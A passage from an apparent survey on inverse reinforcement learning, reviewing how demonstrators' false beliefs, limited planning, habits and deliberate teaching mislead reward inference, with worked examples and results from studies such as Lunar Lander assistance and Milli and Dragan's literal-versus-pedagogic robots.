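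The first sum runs over the recorded actions, and $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the choice rule assigns to each one. This part of the score is low when the values make the person's actions likely. The second part penalises values that don't follow from the known reward and the proposed beliefs. Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for $Q_i$, and the constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the learner could choose values that fitted the actions perfectly and learn nothing about what the person believed.

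The algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn. Even with known rewards, several sets of beliefs may explain the same actions. For example, if the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm could infer that the person expects every action to lead straight there.

Reddy and colleagues use two remedies, known as regularisers. One is to record several tasks. A person who goes left for one target and right for another is unlikely to believe that all actions have the same effect. The other remedy, the action intent prior, assumes that the person expects each action to have an effect that some action really does have in that state:

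$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s,a')\, f(a' \mid s,a)$$

Here $f(a' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a person who takes action $a$ expects the effect of action $a'$. This covers someone who has mixed up the "left" and "down" buttons, but not someone who expects a button to move them across the whole grid.

To test the algorithm, Reddy and colleagues simulated users who mixed up the four movement buttons in a grid of 49 squares. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. It recovered the users' beliefs more accurately with more tasks and when the mix-up was the same on every square. The action intent prior helped in that case, but had varying effects when the mix-up changed from square to square. In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The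 algorithm identified that the user was ignoring inertia.

The test of reward learning used the same grid, with the buttons mixed up in the same way on every square. Reddy and colleagues trained a policy on the reward that each method inferred and measured how much of the true reward the policy collected. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, failed to learn the right rewards. The same IRL method succeeded when it used the user's beliefs about the dynamics, as learned from the training tasks. The simulated user suited this method because its beliefs never changed and it planned almost perfectly according to them.

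### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine training tasks with known rewards. After 9 to 18 practice games, each person played 45 games unaided and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between people.

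The game's physics depend on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The algorithm compared 100 random combinations of these settings to find which would make the players' actions closest to optimal. Game speed mattered most, and the best match was slower than the real game. The players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed.

The assistance program used these inferred beliefs to predict where the player expected an action to take the spacecraft. It then chose the action that would bring the spacecraft closest to that point under the real physics. For each new player, the program used beliefs inferred from earlier players' unassisted games. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted the model to each player's own games, they got the same result.

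With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The table gives some of the other results. The ratings are average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Measure | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
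| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

The unassisted players rated their understanding of the physics slightly above neutral but disagreed that the game carried out their intended actions. They clearly knew they lacked control, so an illusion of control is unlikely to explain their crashes.

The results fit the idea that players had false beliefs about the physics, but they don't rule out slow reactions. A person who understood the game perfectly but couldn't keep up might also play as if it were slower. Assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help a player with either problem.

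Reward recovery was shown only in simulation. In the Lunar Lander study, Reddy and colleagues knew the goal from the start and tested whether the inferred beliefs could help people reach it. They did not try to infer an unknown reward from how people played.

### Why beliefs and rewards are hard to infer together

Without a task whose reward is known, the learner in the tile game can't work out both the player's believed chance of success and the worth of the far tile, however much data it has. The player's behaviour depends on the product of the two. A 90% chance and a worth of 1.5 give 1.35, as do a 50% chance and a worth of 2.7, or a 67.5% chance and a worth of 2, so all three predict the same behaviour.

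The problem gets worse in larger environments. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include beliefs in the count of unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the choice probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ numbers, but the beliefs alone contain $n^2k$. On the grid of 49 squares, 147 numbers would have to determine 9,604. The action intent prior reduces the beliefs to 784 numbers by the same count, which is still too many for a single task to determine.

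Adding environments may not help the learner identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough, but they assume that the learner knows the dynamics the person is planning with. If the learner has to infer the person's beliefs about each new environment, each one adds unknowns as well as evidence. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the goal while keeping the dynamics, and so presumably the person's beliefs, the same.

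Economists often solve the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption is hardest to justify when the person has never seen the environment before. In some settings, researchers can instead safely assume that the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, which assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, this was enough to infer how the players thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning.

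Some methods try to estimate beliefs and rewards together. SERD (Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics) allows for beliefs that differ from reality, but in its original experiments beliefs had to match reality. Reddy and colleagues removed that requirement and tested their version on the grid with the mixed-up buttons. It did better than random, but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

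Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, had more success on a problem with far fewer unknowns. Their simulated animal moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears, and coloured lights give unreliable clues about whether a box contains food. The animal understands how the task works but is wrong about six of the task's parameters. For example, it thinks food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per step, when the true probability is 0.15. The learner has no access to these beliefs, or to how much the animal dislikes travelling and pressing the button that opens a box.

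The learner alternates between estimating what the animal believed at each moment and adjusting the beliefs and costs to make the recorded actions more likely. Wu and colleagues report that this recovered both the internal model and the reward function. This was easier because the learner was given the structure of the task and measured every cost relative to a food reward fixed at 1. The test used only simulated animals, which chose actions the way the learner assumed.

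*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner generally can't infer both a person's reward and the way they turn it into behaviour. Its method therefore learns the connection between behaviour and reward from a dataset of demonstrations with known rewards. This could capture false beliefs without describing them explicitly. But the method's guarantee requires later demonstrations to come from the same distribution as the dataset, including the same kind of behaviour. Data from a familiar kitchen wouldn't meet that requirement if the person then moved to a strange one and misjudged what their actions did there. Researchers would have to collect new examples with known rewards in the unfamiliar environment, or in others that cause similar mistakes.

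### Demonstrators whose beliefs are still changing

Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's internal model stays fixed while the learner observes them. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot but still finds it unintuitive. The assumption is harder to defend for someone who has just entered a new environment.

In the tile game, suppose the player starts as if they had already seen 9 successes in 10 jumps, and adds each new jump to that count. After 7 more successes and 7 failures, they estimate the chance of success at 16 out of 24, or two-thirds, so both tiles seem to be worth 1. One more failure makes the near tile look better, and a player who always picks the better option will switch to it. They then stop gathering evidence about the jump and never learn that its real chance of success is a half.

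A learner that assumes the player's beliefs are accurate would infer from the early jumps that the far tile is worth more than 2. A learner that has correctly measured the player's initial belief of 90% and keeps it fixed does well at first. But when the player switches to the near tile, this learner infers that $0.9w$ is less than 1, so the far tile must be worth less than 1.11. Its correction for false beliefs now causes an error, because the far tile is still worth 1.5.

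To avoid this, the learner could model how the player's beliefs change with experience, but it would have to infer the player's starting confidence and how quickly they learn. Researchers could instead let people practise until their beliefs settle, although it isn't easy to tell when that has happened. The unassisted Lunar Lander players gave "I improved over time" an average rating of only 3.08 out of 7, which might suggest that their beliefs had stopped changing. But Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's participants adapted without seeming to notice, so people's own reports are weak evidence. Researchers could check more directly by having people repeat a task with a known reward at intervals and seeing whether the inferred beliefs have changed, but those demonstrations would provide no new information about the reward.

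## Limited planning and rules of thumb in new tasks

A demonstrator can know exactly what every action does and still fail to work out where a long series of actions leads. With two options at each step, there are 8 possible sequences of three moves and 256 of eight. People therefore use bounded planning, which limits how far ahead they plan, how much detail they include or how many options they consider. They might look only a few steps ahead, reject a sequence of moves because it begins badly, or plan on a simplified map. They might also reuse a route that worked in another task.

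Each of these shortcuts conflicts with the formula for an action's value, which assumes that the person acts as well as possible at every later step. Someone in a familiar place may have found good routes through experience and have little left to plan, but in a new environment they have to work out the route.

### A reward beyond the planning horizon

Suppose a demonstrator stands at a fork. One path leads to a reward of 1, two steps away, and the other to a reward of 3, five steps away. Each path ends at its reward, so the demonstrator can collect only one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near path is worth 0.9 and the far path is worth $0.9^4 \times 3$, or about 1.97. But this demonstrator looks only three steps ahead, sees no reward on the far path, and takes the near one.

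A learner that assumes full planning knows that the near reward is worth 1 and wants to find the worth of the far reward, $w$. If the person always picks the better path, the learner concludes that

$$0.9^4\,w < 0.9, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w < \frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.37$$

The error is larger under the Boltzmann model. With $\beta = 1$, a person who sees a reward of 0.9 on the near path and nothing on the far path takes the near path 71% of the time. The only value of $w$ that fits this rate is zero, so the learner infers that the far reward is worthless, and more demonstrations strengthen this false conclusion.

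A learner that correctly models the person's three-step planning limit won't undervalue the far reward, but it can't learn anything about that reward from this fork. It needs an environment where the reward is close enough for the person to plan for it. If the reward were three steps away, the person would choose it 82% of the time, and the learner could correctly infer that it was worth 3.

Varying the distance also helps distinguish limited planning from false beliefs. The table shows how often three people with $\beta = 1$ would take the far path. All three value the far reward at 3, but one wrongly believes a locked door blocks the path.

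| Steps to the far reward | Looks three steps ahead | Plans fully | Believes the path is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 82% | 29% |
| 4 | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| 5 | 29% | 74% | 29% |

The short-sighted person's choices change abruptly between distances of three and four steps, while the full planner's change gradually. The person with the false belief avoids the far path at every distance. Someone who placed no value on the far reward would do the same, so a learner still needs a task with a known reward to identify false beliefs. Giving people extra thinking time is another useful test, because it might help a short-sighted person look further ahead but wouldn't correct a false belief about the door.

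### Stopping at a loss

When planning ahead, people are especially likely to stop considering a sequence of moves if they come to a large loss. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, call this pruning, like cutting a branch off a tree of possible decisions. They had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. In each trial, the volunteers made two to eight moves and tried to earn as much as possible. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group.

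Pruning, or abandoning a line of thought, cost nothing in the group with losses of 140, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large loss. It cost the other groups money, most of all when the loss was 70. Yet the analysis found no difference between the groups in how much they pruned. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of pruning was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

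A misunderstanding of the game is unlikely to explain this. On half the trials, the volunteers had to choose the whole sequence before making any move, and overall their choices showed that they knew how the boxes were connected. In short sequences, they accepted a large loss to reach a larger gain behind it, but they tended to avoid the same moves at the end of a longer sequence. Someone with a false belief about where a button led would have made the same mistake in both cases.

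A learner that assumes full planning would mistake pruning for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a loss of 100 leads to a gain of 140. The total is 40, but a person who stops thinking at the loss values the sequence at −100. As Huys and colleagues point out, a full planner would value it the same if the loss felt like 240. To tell the two apart, a researcher could make the loss the last move and let the person choose between it and an outcome they are known to value at −150. Someone who prunes would accept the loss, because with no later moves to overlook they would value it at −100, but someone who felt it as 240 would refuse.

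The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. Adding pruning to the model improved its predictions even when the model already accounted for this.

### Simplified maps

People also plan with less detail than they can see. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, gave 161 people 12 mazes, each with a new arrangement of seven obstacles around a fixed cross of walls. They proposed that people plan on a map that includes only some of the obstacles. If $c$ is the set of obstacles on the map, the value of the map is

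$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the map, and $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step lowers $U$ by 1. The last term subtracts 1 for each obstacle on the map, so a person should include an obstacle only if doing so saves more than one step.

After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the formula predicted their ratings. In another experiment, 78 people had to recall where the obstacles were, and they tended to remember those that were far from the best path but important for choosing it. Ho and colleagues also tested people who looked at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, and others who followed a marked trail through the mazes. Recall in these two groups did not fully account for the planners' results.

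Simplified maps of this kind are mostly sensible, so they may distort the learner's inference only slightly. But someone who leaves out an important obstacle walks up to it, turns back and goes around. A learner that assumes full planning then has to attribute the detour to a preference.

A mental map that omits a wall works like a false internal model, but the person can see the wall and could point to it if asked. They left it out because it seemed irrelevant to their goal, such as getting tea, and they might include it if they wanted coffee instead. This is a problem for the method of Reddy and colleagues, which assumes that a person's beliefs are the same for every goal.

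Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good map. Comparing every possible map would take more work than planning with all the obstacles. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people start with a nearly empty map, imagine a route, and add an obstacle when the imagined route is about to run into it. The paper tests this idea on data from the earlier maze experiments. In two of these, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. The new model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the model of Ho and colleagues. The two models were almost equally good at predicting what people remembered.

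If this account is right, a person's map depends partly on which route they happen to imagine first, so two people with the same goal in the same maze could notice different obstacles. A learner couldn't work out either person's map from the maze and the reward alone, and would have to consider several possible maps for each.

### Habits from earlier tasks

Experience can make a person's choices in a new task worse. In the game with six boxes, players who moved from box 6 to box 1 lost 20 but could make a large gain on the next move. Volunteers with at least two moves left correctly chose box 1 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could not reach the gain and should have gone to box 3, which earned them 20, but they still went to box 1 about 40% of the time. Huys and colleagues attribute this to a learned attraction to places that had been rewarding. A learner that assumed full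 planning would infer that the volunteers liked box 1 for its own sake.

People can also carry whole routes over to new tasks. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) found that people in a grid world partly reused an old path for a new task even when a shortcut had opened. Two algorithms that planned each route from scratch succeeded about as often as people did but reused the old path less (39% and 0%). The paper attributes people's reuse to their preparing solutions for possible future tasks while working on the current one.

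Reusing routes from earlier tasks could affect a reward learner that presents people with a series of similar mazes. Someone who follows part of the route from an earlier maze and walks past a shortcut in the current one appears to the learner to value the squares along the way.

### How far ahead people look in new games

People may barely look ahead when they play a completely new game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 302 people play one another at tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variations on it. Nobody played the same game twice. They then compared three models of how the players chose their moves. The first searched one move ahead and scored each option by how much it advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. The second searched about five moves ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated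 way. The third chose moves at random.

The model that looked one move ahead best fit people's moves in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, which the players already knew, and on some unusual games, such as those where completing a line meant losing. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained to consider, models that looked further ahead did about as well.

This is some of the most direct evidence about planning in unfamiliar tasks, but the five-move model also scored positions differently, so its poorer fit can't be attributed to depth alone. The games also belonged to a familiar family, and Collins and colleagues say it is an open question how far ahead people look in other kinds of game.

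Practice seems to increase planning depth. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. Thirty people played against a computer in five sessions. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves and measured depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's search. Depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. The players also overlooked fewer important features of the board, which contributed slightly more to their improvement than deeper planning did. The same two trends appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games.

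In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned more deeply when they had more time but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. Giving demonstrators more time may therefore not make their demonstrations more accurate.

The estimated depths in these experiments were between four and six moves, which seems to conflict with the single move found by Collins and colleagues. Practice may explain some of the difference, since even the first session included repeated games. But van Opheusden and colleagues also warn against taking their figures literally, because their model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When they added a rule for stopping earlier, the estimated depth fell. Depth still increased with practice under different versions of the model, but a learner couldn't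 apply a planning horizon from one of these studies to a new maze.

It may be wrong to assume that people plan a fixed number of steps ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested people on problems that required planning for between one and eight subgoals. They tended to start with a plan of the minimum depth that the problem required. People can also adjust the direction of their search. If they know that the largest rewards lie at the ends of the paths, they tend to check the ends first. Both adjustments depend on knowing something about the structure of the task. At the fork, the person has no sign that they need to look five steps ahead. A designer could provide that sign by telling them that the largest rewards are far away.

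### Inferring goals from unfinished plans

Instead of assuming a fixed horizon, a learner can model the process of planning. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that a person with a particular goal acts as follows:

1. Set a random limit on how many states to consider.
2. Search for a route towards the goal until reaching that limit.
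3. Follow the resulting plan, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, set a new limit and search again.

The search favours states that seem to lie on a cheap route. It picks state $s$ as the next one to explore with probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$, $h(s)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\lambda$ controls how random the search is. In the main tests, the limit averaged 38 states. The model places the randomness in the planning, not in the actions. Someone who has made a bad plan will follow it consistently, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person might slip at any step but always knows the value of every option.

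To infer the goal, the learner keeps several hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened and extends any plan that has run out. It doesn't need to solve the whole environment for every goal in advance.

One test used a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key worked only once. In one example, the simulated person used a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. They should have collected two other keys first, and they never reached the gem. The learner still inferred that they wanted the blue gem.

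Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to watch ten recorded paths, six of which included mistakes or failures, and judge the goal every six steps. The method's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann model. On one path, the simulated person turned back to fetch a key they had missed. The human judges changed their minds about the goal at that point, but the Boltzmann learner's inferences changed little, because it treats going back as a plausible series of slips. These results show that the method interprets behaviour much as human observers do, but not whether people plan in this way.

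The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing a quarter of a path and after seeing three-quarters. The Boltzmann learner had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers let it see the full paths beforehand to decide which states to compute values for.

| Task | Possible goals | Bounded planner, early | Boltzmann, early | Bounded planner, late | Boltzmann, late |
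|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

The bounded-planner method did better than the Boltzmann learner early in three of the four tasks, but worse later in all of them. Without its advance information, the Boltzmann learner could not finish its calculations in the larger tasks and did no better than guessing in the gem maze. Much of the bounded-planner method's practical advantage therefore came from needing less computation. The comparison also favoured this method because the simulated mistakes came from the planning model it assumed.

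In a smaller test with real people, five participants produced 30 paths each in two of the tasks. After three-quarters of a path, the method identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. It was less reliable with some simulated planners. When they estimated the distance to the goal more crudely than the method assumed, accuracy with the blocks fell to 43%, partly because they behaved erratically.

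Some later evidence suggests that the planner is a reasonable model of people in mazes. Chen and colleagues' model, which used a version of the planner to generate imagined routes, predicted which obstacles people would look at. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the planner to also cover people confusing their goal with a similar one or occasionally carrying out an action they hadn't planned.

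The method has to assume a good deal about the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the learner a short list of possible goals and used environments where the effect of each action was certain. They also treated each goal as final, although people often pursue one goal as a means to another.

Identifying a goal is also easier than learning a reward function. At the fork, the method could correctly infer that the person was heading for the near reward. That inference wouldn't reveal how much they would have valued the far one if they had noticed it. A robot that later had to choose between the two for them would need to know this.

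## Demonstrators who teach instead of acting naturally

A person who understands an environment and plans well in it may still take a longer route on purpose, to show the learner something. This is pedagogic behaviour, which is meant to show an observer what the reward is, whereas literal behaviour is meant to obtain the reward. The Boltzmann formula describes only literal behaviour. If the learner's model of the demonstrator doesn't account for teaching, the model is wrong, even though a demonstrator who teaches isn't making a mistake in the ordinary sense.

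*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either surface, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

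Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it calculates

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the robot assumes the person is teaching, it assigns zero probability to the grass being allowed, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have used it. A literal person who happened to choose the pavement can then make the robot certain that the grass is forbidden when it isn't. If the robot instead takes a teacher to be literal, it leans towards the right answer but is less confident than it could be.

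That second mismatch is mild only because the robot considers just two possibilities. Suppose it also considers a third, that the person prefers grass, and gives all three equal odds. A literal person would walk on grass half the time if it were merely allowed and every time if they preferred it. When a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed, the literal robot therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the person preferring it. That probability rises with each further walk, because the teacher stays on the grass, whereas a literal person with no preference would eventually use both surfaces and show the robot that they had none.

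### Why a demonstrator would teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats reward learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore benefits from teaching the robot about it, even if nobody asks them to.

In one of their examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a literal person makes two staples. A robot that assumes literal behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. If it started with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, its average estimate of $\theta$ is now 0.25, so it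 makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person.

If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person has given up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Over both stages, making one of each yields a total of 51, making two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$, and making two paperclips yields $92\theta$. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's estimate is slightly wrong in nearly all of these cases, but it leads to better decisions for the person.

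Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly. They tested the benefit in simulation with 500 random reward functions on a grid. An algorithm produced the teaching demonstrations, but the robot still assumed they were literal. On one map, the literal demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Teaching lowered regret overall. However, the algorithm knew how the robot would interpret each path, which a person would have to guess.

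### What people do when asked to show

People change their behaviour when asked to teach. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 60 online workers. In one, the workers moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Half were paid for reaching the right goal. The others had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

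For two of the goals, some routes pointed clearly to the goal and others stayed ambiguous for most of the way. Workers who were showing took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal. The researchers' model of teaching hadn't predicted the swerving. They suggest that people may swerve to signal that they are heading directly for the goal.

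The other experiment used coloured tiles. Reaching a yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round, and white tiles were worth 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, at 0 points, or dangerous, at −2, giving eight possible reward functions. The workers practised with all eight before the test. Each point was worth two cents, and workers in the showing group received their own points plus those of a partner, who would watch them and then play on a different grid.

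Workers doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing how to do it went out of their way to visit several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for workers doing the task. The two groups earned about the same number of points because crossing a safe tile carried no penalty.

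Ho and colleagues ran a standard IRL algorithm, which assumed literal behaviour, on both sets of paths, and it recovered the rewards better from the showing group. However, they had restricted the algorithm so that no coloured tile could be worth more than zero. It could treat a loop over orange tiles as evidence that orange was safe, but not that the person liked orange. A learner without that restriction might make the same error as the robot that inferred the teacher preferred grass.

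The instructions and the pay changed together in both experiments, so it is unclear which made people teach. The workers in the doing group also weren't told that anyone would learn from them. Neither experiment had a group that was told a program was watching but was neither asked nor paid to teach it, though a person demonstrating for a reward learner might be in that position.

Training may also make people better teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) guided novices while they practised teaching a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practised teaching.

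### Costly signals and human observers

To explain the loops, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, proposed that a teacher earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus for moving the observer's belief towards the truth:

$$R'_t = R_t + \kappa\,\left[b_{t+1}(R) - b_t(R)\right]$$

Here $b_t(R)$ is the probability that a literal observer assigns to the true reward function at time $t$, and $\kappa$ is how much the teacher cares about being understood. When $\kappa$ is zero, the person is literal. The formula can also describe a person who teaches only when doing so sacrifices little reward.

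They also showed all 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been asked to teach. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Observers therefore got most of the benefit of teaching without being told about it.

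Some demonstrators will accept a lower score in order to teach. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), 80 people crossed grids where they lost 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next square, which strong jumpers did three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter. All the demonstrators knew which kind they had, but 41 of them also had to show this to a partner, and they would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

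People who were showing made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those who were not, and the odds that a given jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. Risking a red tile suggests that the jumper is confident, even if the jump fails. Another 320 people watched the recordings, and their odds of identifying the jumper correctly more than doubled when the jumper had been showing. Telling them that the demonstrator was teaching made no difference here.

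A reward learner could misinterpret such a jump. With a strong jumper, the chance of landing on red is a quarter, so the jump has an expected penalty of 2.5 points. Suppose the safe way round scores 1 point less than a successful jump. A literal person would go round, but a teacher might jump. If the learner is given the odds but not the penalty for red, and assumes that the person always takes the better option, it will infer a penalty below 4 points instead of the true 10. A robot that acted on this estimate would take risks that the person would avoid when not teaching.

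Teaching also has to be distinguished from randomness, since both produce detours. In the coloured-tile data, a model of literal behaviour was adequate for the doing group but could not explain the showing group's paths, even when the researchers let it vary how random each person was. In the jumper experiment, however, the teaching model fitted both groups better than the literal one, with a much larger improvement for the showing group. A better fit for the teaching model therefore does not prove that a particular person was teaching.

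### Which wrong assumption is safer

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose between two kinds of robot. A literal robot assumes the person is acting naturally instead of teaching. A pedagogic robot, which other researchers call pragmatic, assumes the person is teaching a literal robot. Milli and Dragan proved that the literal robot is the safer choice if the robot's assumption is going to be wrong.

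Let $H_0$ be the literal person, $H_1$ the pedagogic person, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the literal and pedagogic robots. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff the two share, which could be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The proof takes three steps:

1. $R_1$ is the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$.
2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, so $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$.
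3. $R_0$ is the best possible response to a literal person, so $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$.

Combining steps 2 and 3 gives $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, so on any task, a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person.

The grass example follows this order. The robot's error in the table is the squared difference between its probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if grass is allowed, 0 if it isn't), averaged over both possibilities.

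| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

The second step matters most. It assumes that the literal robot learns at least as well from a person's attempts to teach, even imperfect ones, as it would from natural behaviour. This assumption can fail when the person misjudges what the robot is considering, as the teacher who never left the grass did.

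### Sixty people and eight rewards

Milli and Dragan then tested the four pairings on the demonstrations from the 60 workers in the coloured-tile experiment. The robot started by assigning equal probability to the eight reward functions, observed a demonstration, and picked the most probable one. It used Ho and colleagues' models of literal and pedagogic people, with the settings that had best reproduced human paths.

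As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, which the theorem does not predict. Although that difference was not statistically significant, the pedagogic robot showed no advantage with the people it was designed for.

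The pedagogic robot outperformed the other robot with simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly. The first step of the proof guarantees this only for a person who behaves as $R_1$ assumes, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had acted literally. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a population in which 70.0% taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

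In another model, people switch between teaching and acting literally from one move to the next. The best single estimate for the whole group was an even mixture, and the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who used it. Accuracy fell to 90% again when each simulated person had their own mixture, estimated from a real participant. Because people differed, accuracy was lower than the average amount of teaching would suggest.

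This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that neither mixture covers. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the stronger reason to prefer a literal robot. But their evidence comes from one grid and one group of workers, and the comparison that surprised them was too close to show that a literal robot is better with teachers in general.

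### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot's estimates of the reward by giving it a more accurate model of people, the move-by-move mixture. The mixture predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either pure model, but the robot's estimates did not improve.

They explain how this can happen with a small example, which also works in the drinks corridor. Suppose each person goes left, waits or goes right, and a researcher who knows their tastes records three tea-lovers and six coffee-lovers. Two models of their behaviour agree about tea-lovers but not about coffee-lovers:

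| | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-lovers recorded | 2 | 1 | 0 |
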